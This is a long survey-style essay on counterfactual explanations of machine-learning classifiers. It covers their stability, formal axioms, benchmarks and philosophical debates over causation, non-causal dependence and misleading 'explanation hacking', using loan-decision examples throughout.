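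These attacks exploit the tendency of search programs to get stuck far from the best answer, rather than the definition itself. Leofante and Potyka showed that a change in the data can't reduce the distance to the true nearest counterfactual by more than the size of that change, so an auditor with an exact method would have found the easy option from the original data. Exact methods can be too slow for large models, but Slack and colleagues found that random starting points, fewer adjustable features and simpler models all made the explanations harder to manipulate.

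### A fault in the definition or a fact about the classifier

Artelt and colleagues regard instability as a kind of unfairness. In their example, a lender rejects two financially similar people, then tells one to earn slightly more and the other to earn a lot more and change several other things. This would be unfair, but it could happen only if the search failed to find the nearest change or the distance was a bad measure of effort.

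When the explanation jumps from income to savings, however, both explanations are correct, because the first applicant is closer to the income threshold and the second to the savings threshold. The mistake is giving only one explanation when another is almost as good. A definition that requires the single nearest input encourages this, even though Wachter and colleagues themselves recommended giving several.

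Someone who wants to contest a decision may also need the exact nearest counterfactual, however fragile it is. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) considers the rule that people with very similar features should get the same decision. If the nearest counterfactual is close enough for the rule to apply, the classifier has broken the rule, and either the person's decision or the one for the counterfactual is open to challenge. A program that adds a safety margin could hide this evidence by returning a more distant input.

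Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, argue that lenders should state how far each explanation holds. They call a counterfactual stable if every input in some box around it also gets the desired outcome, and stable around the input if the same recommended change works for everyone in some box around the original applicant. They prove that a counterfactual gives reliable information about the classifier's behaviour if and only if it is stable in at least one of these ways.

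An exact nearest change has neither kind when features are continuous, because it lies on the decision boundary. It can still be useful. Günther and colleagues require only that a counterfactual be a nearby input with a different outcome, and an applicant who knows that the change is the nearest one also learns that no smaller change would have worked.

One of their example cards, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant with no savings to save 100 Deutsche Marks. Saving more is fine, according to the card, but opening a checking account could undo the benefit. The same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old. Conjunctive counterfactuals also list which other features can vary, but they don't guarantee the outcome if the applicant saves more than the stated amount.

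A box can be too small to be useful, so the card also has to give the box's size. For the classifier with the interval, a card could recommend an increase of 1.2 for any instance between −0.2 and 1, and a decrease of 1.2 for any instance between −1 and 0.2. The instances at 0.01 and −0.01 are in both ranges, so they would get identical cards.

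## Formal criteria and benchmarks for a good explanation

Input stability is one of several criteria researchers use to compare explanation programs. Guidotti's *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them* surveys about 60 methods and defines the most common criteria. In the table, b is the classifier, x the instance, x′ the altered input and d a distance.

| Criterion | Requirement | Usual measure | Needs a causal model? |
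|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | the outcome changes | b(x′) ≠ b(x) | no |
| Proximity | the total change is small | d(x, x′) | no |
| Sparsity | few features change | share of features with x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ | no |
| Plausibility | x′ resembles real data | distance from x′ to the nearest real record, or density of the data around x′ | no |
| Actionability | only features that people can change differ | every changed feature is on an approved list | no |
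| Diversity | several answers differ from one another | average d(x′, x″) over pairs of answers | no |
| Causality | x′ keeps the known causal relations among features | none in the survey | yes |

Guidotti writes that a counterfactual is entirely plausible only if it respects causal relations. For example, a longer loan usually means a higher interest rate, so an explanation that changes the length should change the rate too. But he knew of no paper that had measured how well a method respects causal relations, so his comparison leaves causality out.

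Plausibility partly makes up for the lack of a causal model, because a program that stays close to real records will mostly reproduce the correlations among features, but it can't replace one. Many real people may have a salary of just over 100,000 and savings of 25,000, but whether the applicant in Beckers's loan example would have both after a raise depends on how much of the raise they would save. A list of changeable features isn't enough to determine this either, since it may include both salary and savings without linking them.

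Guidotti's causal criterion also suits the backtracking definition of a counterfactual better than the interventionist one. It requires a changed feature to keep its known relations with both its causes and its effects, whereas an intervention cuts the feature off from its causes.

### Nine axioms

Amgoud and Cooper investigate which requirements can be satisfied together. They treat an explainer as a function L that takes a query Q and returns a set of partial assignments. The query consists of the features with their possible values, a classifier κ and an instance x. A partial assignment gives values to some of the features, such as "deposit = 1". Amgoud and Cooper call every partial assignment E in L(Q) a counterfactual, and propose nine axioms.

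| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | every query gets an explanation | L(Q) ≠ ∅ |
| Non-triviality | no explanation is empty | ∅ ∉ L(Q) |
| Equivalence | instances of the same class get the same explanations | if κ(x) = κ(x′), then L(Q) = L(Q′) |
| Feasibility | E contains only values that the instance has | E ⊆ x |
| Coreness | E contains only values that every member of the class has | E ⊆ Core(κ(x)) |
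| Sceptical validity | changing all of E and nothing else always changes the class | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every y that differs from x exactly on E |
| Novelty | E contains only values that the instance lacks | E ∩ x = ∅ |
| Strong validity | every input containing E has a different class | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every y ⊇ E |
| Weak validity | writing E into the instance changes its class | κ(x↓E) ≠ κ(x) |

Here x↓E is the instance after the values in E have replaced its own.

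Some axioms follow from others. Strong validity implies weak validity, which implies non-triviality, and coreness implies feasibility. Novelty and non-triviality together imply sceptical validity, but only vacuously, because no input can differ from the instance by losing values that the instance never had.

Amgoud and Cooper also prove that an explainer with success cannot have any of these combinations:

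- non-triviality and coreness
- feasibility and sceptical validity
- feasibility and weak validity
- novelty and strong validity
- non-triviality, feasibility and novelty
- non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility
- non-triviality, equivalence and novelty

Success appears in every conflict because an explainer that never returns anything meets the other eight axioms trivially.

Two of the conflicts arise with any classifier. Feasibility conflicts with weak validity because writing an instance's own values back into it changes nothing. The second conflict arises because a set that contains only values the instance has and only values it lacks must be empty.

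The lender's approved applicants also show four more conflicts between criteria. They have no value in common, so an explanation that satisfies coreness must be empty, and so must a feasible explanation that is the same for all of them. A shared explanation can't be made of new values either, because every possible value belongs to some approved applicant. Novelty also conflicts with strong validity. Applicant C has a job and a deposit but no guarantor. The lender also approves C's exact opposite, who has only a guarantor, so no set of values that C lacks can guarantee a refusal.

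The remaining conflict, between feasibility and sceptical validity, can arise only if some feature, such as income, has more than two values. If every feature is yes-or-no, some set of changes always works and each change can be made in only one way.

### Five kinds of counterfactual

Different groups of axioms single out five kinds of explanation. A "necessary reason" is something present whose absence would change the decision, and a "sufficient reason" is something whose presence would change it. The table applies Amgoud and Cooper's definitions to the lender's rule and lists only the smallest reasons of each kind.

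| Kind | Axioms | Why was A refused? | Why was C approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | coreness, non-triviality | no guarantor | none |
| Sceptical necessary | feasibility, sceptical validity | no deposit; no guarantor | a job; a deposit |
| Global sufficient | strong validity | would change with a guarantor, or with a job and a deposit | would change with no job and no guarantor, or with no deposit and no guarantor |
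| Sceptical sufficient | novelty, strong validity | would change with a guarantor | none |
| Credulous sufficient | novelty, weak validity | would change with a deposit, or with a guarantor | would change with no job, or with no deposit |

Global reasons are the same for everyone in a class. All refused applicants lack a guarantor, so lacking one is a global necessary reason for refusal. Sceptical and credulous sufficient reasons differ in what they guarantee. For example, a deposit works for A only together with the job.

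For each kind, Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer satisfies the listed axioms exactly when everything it returns is of that kind. They describe sceptical necessary, global sufficient and sceptical sufficient reasons as new. Global sufficient reasons are not entirely new, at least when there are only two classes. A's global sufficient reasons are "a guarantor" and "a job and a deposit", which are the minimal sufficient sets for approval.

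Nearest-change explanations belong in the last row, whatever the distance. Minimal changing sets do too, once the program adds the new values. Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer has success, novelty and weak validity exactly when it ranks all partial assignments, with new values that change the decision ahead of everything else, and returns the top ones. The two definitions differ only in the ranking. A nearest-change explainer ranks answers by distance. With minimal changing sets, one answer ranks above another only if its features are a proper subset of the other's, so Applicant D, who has none of the three qualifications, gets both "a guarantor" and "a job and a deposit".

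Logicians usually leave the new values out when they write a minimal changing set, as in "A's lack of a deposit". A set written this way is a necessary reason, and if the features are yes-or-no, it is also a sceptical reason.

Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, where they exist, seem to suit people best, because a single short reason covers every alternative value. They base this on earlier research showing that people like concise explanations, not on a test of the five kinds. C's row of "none" shows that an explanation with a stronger guarantee may not exist.

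None of the nine axioms involves causal relations among features. Amgoud and Cooper treat causality as an extra property that could help to choose among explanations of any kind. But weak validity conflicts with some causal explanations. In Karimi and colleagues' loan example, a raise to 85,000 gets the loan approved only because savings rise as a result. The partial assignment "salary = 85,000" violates weak validity because the axiom holds savings fixed, which leaves the score below the threshold. The assignment satisfies the axiom only if it also lists the new savings, but then it describes the result of the action rather than the action itself.

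### Scores on the usual criteria

Guidotti tested some of the surveyed programs on several datasets and classifiers. He measured most of the criteria in the first table, along with stability, running time and "discriminative power". To measure discriminative power, he trained a very simple classifier on only the instance and its counterfactuals, then tested how accurately it classified real records nearby. This classifier stands in for a person trying to learn from the examples.

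No method achieved every property. Programs that minimize a formula are easy to tune for some criteria but tend to fall short on others, and they are often slow. Programs that pick real records, or combine values from them, had the best balance but were not outstanding on any criterion. Guidotti presents the results as a showcase, not a final ranking, because researchers don't agree on how to evaluate explanations.

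CARLA, a Python library from 2021, made explanation methods easier to compare by collecting them with datasets and measures. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, point out that it still lets each study choose its own classifiers, data preparation and limits on what can change, so a better score may reflect the set-up rather than the method. Their benchmark standardizes these choices. It covers 14 methods and 18 datasets, trains two kinds of model for each task, and measures validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility.

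Most methods that explain one decision at a time almost always changed the outcome, so they differed on the other measures. CADEX, which adapts a technique for attacking classifiers, stayed closest to the original inputs. DiCE changed the fewest features. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which learn the distribution of the data, found inputs where real data are common. Wachter and colleagues' method also stayed close to the original inputs, but its results could lie where data are sparse. Average running times ranged from under a second to nearly eight minutes. Methods that look for one rule for a whole population had a harder task, and one of them, AReS, changed the outcome for only 17% of cases on census data.

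Furman and colleagues conclude, as Guidotti did, that no method is best at everything. This is partly because the criteria conflict. Suppose a lender approves incomes from 40,000 and most approved applicants earn about 60,000. For an applicant earning 35,000, an exact nearest-change program returns 40,000, while a program that looks for typical approved applicants returns something near 60,000. No program can do best on both proximity and plausibility, so someone has to decide which matters more for the person reading the explanation.

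The same conflict appears in explanations of text classifiers. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested five methods on 1,000 film-review sentences and 1,000 question-sentence pairs. One classifier judged whether a review was positive, and the other whether the sentence answered the question. The table gives the share of edits that changed the classifier's label and the perplexity of the edited text. Perplexity is a measure of naturalness based on a language model, and lower values mean more natural text.

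| Method | How it edits | Reviews: label changed | Reviews: perplexity | Questions: label changed | Questions: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | substitutes the words with the most effect | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| CLOSS | does the same, but only with plausible words | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
| Polyjuice | rewrites with a small language model trained for this | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |
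| FIZLE, simple | prompts GPT-4 Turbo for a counterfactual | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | has GPT-4 Turbo choose the important words first | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

The language models wrote more natural text, but they usually failed to change the label on the questions. HotFlip and CLOSS had an advantage here because they can use the classifier's internals to find which words matter. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, as GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old. The table also shows a weakness in the measures, whichever models are tested. HotFlip was designed to attack classifiers, yet it scores well on validity, makes the smallest edits to the reviews, and does poorly only on perplexity.

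### Tests with a known causal effect

Another approach is to measure how much a change affects a classifier, then compare this with what the explanation implies. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) does this for restaurant reviews. The researchers started with 2,299 real reviews and paid people to rewrite them as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. For example, a review that praised the lobster might complain about it instead. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people checked the aspects in each text and gave it a star rating.

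For a classifier N that predicts the stars, the effect of an edit is

N(edited review) − N(original review)

An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the edited review, and its error is the distance between the estimate and the measured effect.

The effects on the classifier sometimes differed from those on human readers. Changing the food from bad to good raised the readers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average and the classifier's by 1.90, while the same change to service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42. Because the benchmark tests explanations of the classifier's output rather than readers' opinions, an accurate explanation would give service more weight than readers did.

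Most of the explanation methods did worse than a simple baseline called matching. To estimate the effect of bad food, matching finds a real review that describes bad food but has the same other aspects as the original, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two. The methods in this first test mostly worked on the classifier's internal representations or on averages, and did not write counterfactual texts. In a later study, Gat and colleagues had language models write the counterfactuals, and this approach did better than matching.

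*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reversed that result with a new source of ground truth. It uses structural causal models written for three tasks: predicting violence against nurses at work, detecting diseases from online posts, and judging job applicants from personal statements. GPT-4o turned each set of values from these models into a text, using a fixed template and a few invented facts about its author.

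To make a counterfactual, the researchers intervene on one feature in the causal model. GPT-4o then writes a new text from the resulting values, using the same template and invented facts. In the job applications, for example, gender affects an applicant's quality only through features such as education and work experience, so changing the gender can also change the education described in the statement.

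The scores below are averages over the three tasks and five classifiers. "Correct order" is how often a method identifies which of two changes has the greater effect on a class's score, so random guessing would get about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted features | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general similarity of the texts | 0.49 | 0.65 |
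| Counterfactual written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people produced the earlier counterfactuals. Workers made small edits to short reviews, and language models are good at imitating such edits. In the new test, a counterfactual has to follow equations that the language model has never seen. Matching has an advantage because it can use 500 texts produced by those equations. The comparison is fair if a real user would have such data, but it doesn't show that language models reason badly about causes. The model that wrote the counterfactuals, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is also old.

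A smaller experiment on the job applications bears more directly on the choice between definitions. The researchers compared four prompts for the language model. One told it to keep every other feature the same, as a contrastive definition would. Another told it to keep the causes of the changed feature the same and listed the features that might change as a result. The paper calls this causal prompt the best of the four, but the contrastive prompt scored slightly better in its results, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and a correct order of 0.58 against 0.54. The test covered only one task and three classifiers, but it gives no sign that causal instructions helped, even though the correct answers came from a causal model.

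The texts are artificial, but the test measures effects on a classifier, so the equations don't have to describe real hiring or real diseases. It would be a more serious problem if the texts failed to express the intended values. Human checkers found 94% of the values in the texts overall, but only 85% in the job applications.

### Can a benchmark choose between the definitions?

The usual scores favour contrastive definitions. In Karimi and colleagues' loan example, the nearest change alters only the savings, while the easiest intervention raises the salary, which in turn raises the savings. A benchmark that compares the resulting inputs with the original therefore rates the nearest change better on both sparsity and proximity, even if the causal model is correct.

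Karimi and colleagues' own measure of effort has the opposite bias. Neither score is wrong, but each reflects a choice about whether to count changes that follow automatically from other changes.

The tests with known effects also depend on how the correct counterfactual is defined. The restaurant-review test holds everything else constant, as in a contrastive definition, while the artificial-text test lets the effects of a change spread, as in a causal one. Because the two tests measure different quantities, a method could do well on one and badly on the other, which may account for some of the reversal. These benchmarks can show which method best implements a given definition, but they are weak evidence about which definition to use.

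A fairer test of advice would have simulated applicants follow each method's recommendations and count how many get the loan. The tests of LEWIS and of performative validity came close to this. Such a simulation needs a causal model to generate the applicants, and a causal method given the same model has an advantage. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* notes that real causal models are often unknown, so the causal methods should work from an estimated model, with the errors a lender would probably make, while the simulation uses the true one. The result would then depend on the size of those errors, which also determines whether a real applicant should trust causal advice.

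## Whether a definition without causes is justified

Each benchmark is based on a view of what a correct explanation is, so benchmarks can't settle whether explanations have to name causes. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, think explanations do have to. They judge explanations by "causability", a term from medical AI for how well an explanation gives a human expert a causal understanding. They reviewed 25 programs that find counterfactuals for any kind of classifier and marked only one as causal, a method for recourse when the causal model is uncertain. They argue that most of the others produce "spurious correlations" instead of causes and effects, so the explanations can be wrong or biased.

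The charge that a definition without causes captures only correlations is right about the world but mostly wrong about the classifier. In Beckers's example, renting a safety deposit box doesn't make anyone a better borrower, but it can still be true that the classifier would have approved an applicant with a box. A program checks this by experiment, changing the entry and running the classifier again. The charge is stronger against methods like LIME, which fits a simple model that can misdescribe the classifier.

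Baron takes up a narrower form of the challenge, asking only what caused the classifier to give one output rather than another and setting aside how the features affect one another in the world. On Baron's view, people understand why something happened only if they have a true belief about what caused it. An explanation can feel satisfying without giving them such a belief, perhaps because it is familiar or suggests a clear plan. Baron therefore wants any method to be guaranteed to name only causes and to leave none out.

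### Dependence without causation

A counterfactual can be true without describing a causal relation. If a diamond's molecules were not in a tight lattice, the diamond would not be hard. But the lattice doesn't cause the hardness the way a blow causes a crack, because being hard partly consists in having such a structure. Someone who had not written "a" would not have written "party", but writing the "a" is part of writing the word, not a cause of it. Baron adds an example from mathematics, where nothing causes anything. If 13 had not been prime, it would have had factors other than 1 and itself.

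Lewis's requirement that cause and effect be separate events excludes these cases. But Baron thinks other counterexamples defeat Lewis's account and turns to the philosopher James Woodward, who defines causes by interventions. In Baron's version, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability while all the other variables stay fixed.

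For a loan decision, the test works like this:

1. Use one variable for each entry on the form and one for the decision.
2. Choose an entry and hold all the others at their actual values.
3. Try every other value of the chosen entry.
4. If any of them changes the decision, the entry is a cause.

Applicant C has a job and a deposit but no guarantor. The job and the deposit pass the test, and the guarantor entry fails.

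Under Woodward's wording, the other variables can be held fixed at any values, not only their actual ones. The guarantor entry would then also meet the definition, since it determines the outcome for someone who has no job. Woodward's version would be a good way to find out which entries the lender's rule uses. Baron's choice of actual values fits better when the question is about a decision about one person.

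The test alone doesn't exclude the diamond, because rearranging the molecules would change the hardness. It works only if the variables stand for separate things, and it is disputed whether a classifier's input and output are separate in this sense.

### Why a nearest change always names a cause

If a nearest-change explanation alters a single entry, that entry passes Woodward's test. But many explanations alter several entries, and some alter more than 20. In Applicant B's case, no entry passes on its own, because B has a job, a deposit and a guarantor.

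Baron solves this by letting one variable stand for a group of entries. For B, a single variable covers the job and the guarantor, and its values are the four combinations of the two. Changing it from "both" to "neither", with the deposit fixed, leads to a refusal, so the job and the guarantor are jointly a cause and each is "part of a cause".

The same argument works for any nearest change. One can combine all the altered entries into one variable and hold the rest fixed. The program has already found that the alteration changes the outcome, so the variable passes the test. Baron concludes that nearest-change explanations always meet the first guarantee.

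Grouping also handles entries that can't vary independently. In the extreme case where every entry depends on every other, one variable covers the whole form, and Baron accepts that every entry is then part of a cause.

### How a distance can hide race

Nearest-change explanations don't meet the second guarantee. Baron shows this with a classifier that has only three possible inputs, the actual one and two that get a different outcome. The nearer of the two differs from the actual input in one feature, and the farther differs in another. Both features pass Woodward's test, but a program that looks for the nearest change returns only the first.

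A dishonest lender could choose a distance measure that keeps race out of an explanation. Baron imagines an applicant, Alex, who suspects that the classifier refused him because of his race. The lender has built a distance that puts any input with a different race farther away than any input that changes the outcome in another way. Suppose Alex would have got the loan with 4,000 more in income, or with a different race and nothing else changed. If the lender counts each 1,000 of income as one unit and a change of race as 1,000 units, the distances are 4 and 1,000, so the lender tells Alex only about income. The explanation is true, and Alex could confirm it by getting a raise of 4,000 and applying again.

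A program that considers only achievable changes would almost certainly leave race out too, without any dishonesty.

Baron concludes that applicants should get two lists. One contains every cause, so that they can decide whether to contest the decision. The other contains nearby, achievable changes for those who want to apply again. The list of causes might be long, so Baron suggests a searchable database. Computing the list might also take too long, because with 20 features there are 1,048,575 possible sets of features, each with many combinations of values. However, logicians' programs can already list every minimal changing set quickly for some classifiers.

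### Does grouping make the first guarantee too easy?

The argument from grouping answers the objection that these explanations contain only spurious correlations, at least with respect to the classifier. But the guarantee it provides is very weak, because any program that checks its answers by running the classifier meets it, including one that picks an approved applicant at random and lists every difference. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the nearest change to any other.

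Baron's definition of "part of a cause" is also too broad. Once one entry passes the test, so does every group containing it, because an intervention can change that entry and leave the others alone. For example, applicant A has a job and needs either a deposit or a guarantor. The group {job, guarantor} passes, so A's job counts as part of a cause of the refusal, although it didn't contribute to the refusal. If the form asked for a favourite colour, that would be part of a cause too. Baron's sample of a full list has separate groups with nothing superfluous in them, which suggests that Baron intends a condition like Halpern's AC3, but the procedure for making the list doesn't include one.

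A variant of Alex's case shows that the choice of condition matters. Suppose a different race would not have changed the decision by itself, but would have reduced the raise he needed from 4,000 to 2,000. Income alone can change the decision, so {income} is the only minimal changing set. Race would not appear in a complete list of minimal changing sets, and Halpern's 2015 definition would not count it as part of any cause.

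This verdict has some merit, since a person of another race with Alex's income would also have been refused. But the lender requires Alex to get twice as large a raise as that person, and he would want to know this before contesting the decision. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition does count race as a cause here, because it lets us suppose that Alex earns 2,000 more, and at that income his race decides the outcome.

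Another remedy is to look at specific changes instead of sets of features, and require that no part of the change would have been enough on its own. Alex would get the loan with a different race and 2,000 more in income, but not with only one of these changes, so both count.

| Test | Does Alex's race count? | Would an entry that the classifier ignores count? |
|---|---|---|
| Baron's grouping, as stated | yes | yes |
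| Minimal changing sets and Halpern's 2015 causes | no | no |
| Halpern and Pearl's 2005 causes | yes | no |
| No smaller part of the same change is enough | yes | no |

Under ordinary distances, an exact nearest change always passes the test in the last row, because undoing an unnecessary alteration would bring the input closer to the original. Adding this condition would give the first guarantee some content, since it would rule out the random approved applicant and the favourite colour. Nearest-change explanations would still meet the guarantee.

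### A classifier as a mathematical object

Baron assumes that a classifier's input can cause its output. Buijsman (2026) denies this in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, although he used Woodward's causal framework in earlier work. He argues that a trained classifier is a mathematical object, a function fitted to data. The lender's rule gives "approve" for a job, a deposit and no guarantor in the same way that addition gives 4 for 2 and 2, without one event causing another.

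Buijsman argues that software is distinct from any machine running it, in response to the objection that lenders run classifiers on computers, where electrical signals cause other signals. He agrees that the signals are causes, but points out that programmers write software to run on many machines, and that it sets a standard a particular machine can fail to meet. The machine gives the same answers as the abstract function as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works. He thinks the need for these conditions shows that the function and the machine are different things.

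This doesn't make explanation impossible, because the output still depends on the input. Buijsman takes Woodward's four conditions for an intervention and removes the word "cause":

- The intervention sets the input to a new value.
- The input then no longer depends on whatever usually determines it.
- The change affects the output only through the input.
- The intervention is unrelated to anything else that affects the output.

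Someone who changes an entry and reruns the classifier can meet all four conditions. Structural equations can also be used without causation, since they need only a suitable relation of dependence. The equation approve = (job ∧ deposit) ∨ guarantor is written the same way whether its equals sign represents causation or calculation.

Counterfactuals in pure mathematics are harder to understand, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Baron, with Mark Colyvan and David Ripley, proposed that such counterfactuals are about impossible worlds, ordered by similarity. We usually don't need impossible worlds for counterfactuals about a classifier's decision, because C could have filled in the form differently and the function would have been the same.

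Buijsman applies the same idea to training. Some face recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because most of the training photographs showed people with lighter skin. More varied training data reduced the gap. So the function a system learns depends on its training data, just as its output depends on its input. This dependence explains the gap in accuracy, which no change to a single input photograph could explain.

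The argument is convincing about functions, but an applicant usually wants to know why the lender's system refused a loan on a particular day. That refusal is an event, and it has causes even if the function doesn't. Buijsman could therefore be right about how to explain why the function gives "refuse" for this form, and Baron about how to explain why the lender's system refused this person.

### The problem of direction

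If explanation doesn't require causes, something else has to give it the direction that Halpern and Pearl wanted structural equations to provide. Dependence alone can hold in both directions. C's approval depends on the job and the deposit, but if the lender had refused C, something on C's form would have been different.

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley answer that the input determines the output, but not vice versa. Under the lender's rule, for example, everything on C's form together determines the decision, but a refusal doesn't determine what is on the form, because three different kinds of applicant are refused. *Explanatory abstractions* (Jansson and Saatsi, 2019) defends a similar view.

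Lange (2021) objects to this answer in *Asymmetry as a challenge to counterfactual accounts of non-causal explanation*. Buijsman reports two of his examples. In the first, a stone breaks a window. If the window had not broken, presumably nobody would have thrown the stone, since that departs less from what happened than making the glass bulletproof. So the backward question has a definite answer too. In the second, a mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children. The numbers explain why each child gets seven and two are left over, but given enough detail about the result, we can work back to the numbers equally well.

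Buijsman thinks classifiers make the objection stronger. Given an outcome and a distance, a nearest-change program returns a particular input. If that distance is the right measure of closeness, there is a definite backward counterfactual, namely that if the decision had been different, the form would have contained that input. For some classifiers, a backward counterfactual doesn't even require a distance. If a lender approved everyone with a guarantor and nobody else, the decision and the guarantor entry would each determine the other.

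He bases his own answer on the order in which software runs. A computer needs the form before it can work out the decision, and the training data before it can produce the classifier. Changing the decision partway through a run doesn't alter the form. This order gives the right direction in the case of the lender who approves only people with guarantors, where the appeal to an unsettled input fails.

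Nearest-change programs are not a counterexample, even though they start with the outcome and then produce an input. Such a program did not decide the application, and it has to run the classifier from input to outcome to check each candidate.

However, Buijsman accepts that this answer relies on causes. The order of steps matters because earlier steps in a running machine cause later ones, so his non-causal explanations get their direction from causes. This is consistent if, as Lange suggests, different non-causal explanations can get their direction from different sources. Relying on causes also makes Buijsman's position much closer to Baron's than it first appears.

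### Support for non-causal explanation

Like Buijsman, other philosophers separate explanation from causation. Woodward himself has extended his account to cases where one thing depends on another without being its effect, and Alexander Reutlinger has developed a counterfactual theory that covers both causal and non-causal explanations. Jansson and Saatsi argue that highly abstract explanations have much in common with causal ones, and oppose treating them as explanatory in a distinct way. On these views, a contrastive definition can count as a definition of explanation even if the dependence it describes is only mathematical.

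Lange objects to the idea that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for non-causal explanation, not to non-causal explanation itself. In *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*, he also raises difficulties for counterfactual accounts of why some mathematical proofs explain their theorems. Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, accepts that the problem of direction is serious and proposes a solution based on the theory within which the explanation is given.

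Jansson argues in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement* that causal theories have difficulty making sense of disputes over what explains what. She thinks this threatens one of the main reasons for adopting a causal theory, that it seems to account for the direction of explanation.

Some explanations of classifiers are hard to fit into a causal theory at all. Buijsman's example is a theorem about fairness by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose that a disease is more common in women than in men. Except in special cases, any test that estimates a person's risk of having it must then do at least one of three things:

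- give estimates that are systematically too high or too low for one sex
- give healthy people of one sex a higher average risk than healthy people of the other
- give people with the disease a higher average risk if they are of one sex than if they are of the other

The theorem explains why a developer who removes one of these faults keeps finding another. It doesn't describe a process, so the order of execution can't determine the direction of explanation, and Buijsman accepts that something else must. None of the definitions of counterfactual explanation considered so far cover this explanation, because no change to a patient's features would remove the conflict.

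### Causes or reasons

People often hear an explanation of a decision as a statement of somebody's reasons. "We refused the loan because you have no deposit" suggests that the lender thinks saving is a sign of reliability. Some philosophers argue that explanations of classifiers state reasons in this sense. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against them and concludes that other types of explanation, such as causal ones, are a better model.

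Graff considers two accounts of what it is to have a reason. On the first, reasons are states that cause or dispose someone to act, and involve an attitude about what counts in favour of acting. It is unclear how an opaque classifier's internal states could amount to such an attitude. On the second, giving someone's reasons means showing the decision in a favourable light from their point of view, which assumes that they have recognisable beliefs and concerns. Opaque classifiers don't meet that condition. Graff warns that talk of reasons creates false expectations and might lead people to rely on these systems too much.

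This supports Baron less than it might seem to. Graff contrasts causes with reasons, not with mathematical dependence, and Buijsman's account doesn't attribute beliefs to the classifier either. On both accounts, telling an applicant "Without a deposit, the classifier refuses you" doesn't imply that anyone has a good argument for requiring deposits.

The difference between reasons and causes also affects how far an explanation can be simplified. People usually accept a short statement of reasons from a human decision-maker without a complete causal history. Several researchers have inferred that short explanations should be enough for algorithms too, since human decisions are equally opaque. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects this inference, denying that the two are equally opaque. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) further argues that the motives for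 a legal right to explanation call for something that may be impossible to extract from an automated system.

### When a true explanation misleads

Every explanation that names a few features leaves others out. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe how this can mislead people even when every word is true. A bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old applicant, and two counterfactuals are available:

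- If the applicant were five to ten years younger, the bank would have approved the loan.
- With $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more in annual income, the bank would also have approved it.

They suppose that age weighed most in the decision, and that the change in age is the closest one to the boundary between approval and refusal. A program that offers only achievable changes will give the answer about debt. The applicant learns what to do but not that the decision depended mainly on age, and may think their finances were to blame.

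Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a fire in a block of flats that spread because the builder used flammable materials that broke the safety rules. Let us suppose that the fire also would not have spread if the tenants had put fountains along their walls instead of bookshelves. That counterfactual gives the tenants something they could do next time, but as an explanation it would be absurd and would shift the blame onto them.

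The problem is worse when a classifier is complicated, because it may have thousands of true counterfactuals for a single decision. A company can then search for one that suits it, or give different people different ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking, after "p-hacking", where researchers keep trying analyses until one gives a publishable result. Baron's first guarantee doesn't prevent this, because all of these counterfactuals would meet it.

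They recommend explanations that aim at understanding, which should give the core of what a decision depends on before its periphery. For instance, the Moon's gravity has some effect on a falling apple, but the core of the explanation is the ripening stem and the Earth's gravity. They admit that nobody has a settled way to tell the core from the periphery. One suggestion is to look for features that matter in many applicants' cases, which could reveal a general bias but might miss what was unusual about a particular refusal. The problem with closeness to the boundary is that it depends on how distance is measured, as Alex's case shows.

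Woodward's test doesn't solve this either, although Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think it might help in principle. The test sorts features into causes and non-causes, so a full list of causes would include age alongside debt and income without showing that age mattered more.

They also argue that an explanation may describe an impossible change. Nobody can become ten years younger, but if the classifier learned from data in which age varied freely, that change shows how the classifier works. A causal definition that allows only changes that could happen in an applicant's life would exclude this explanation. Their argument seems right for someone who wants to understand or contest a decision.

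Their main conclusion is that explanations aimed at understanding are ethically preferable to advice. That ranking matters most if an applicant can get only one explanation. If applicants got both kinds, as Baron proposes, the 65-year-old would learn about age as well as debt.

### What difference the dispute makes to an applicant

Suppose Baron and Buijsman both explain the decision about Applicant C, using the same test and the same form. Baron says that the job and the deposit each caused the approval, while Buijsman says that the output depended on each of them. C would learn the same two facts from both explanations and could draw the same conclusions about what would happen without the job or the deposit. To that extent, the disagreement is about the word "cause". The same is true of the choice between minimal changing sets and causes under Halpern's 2015 definition, which match when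 features are independent.

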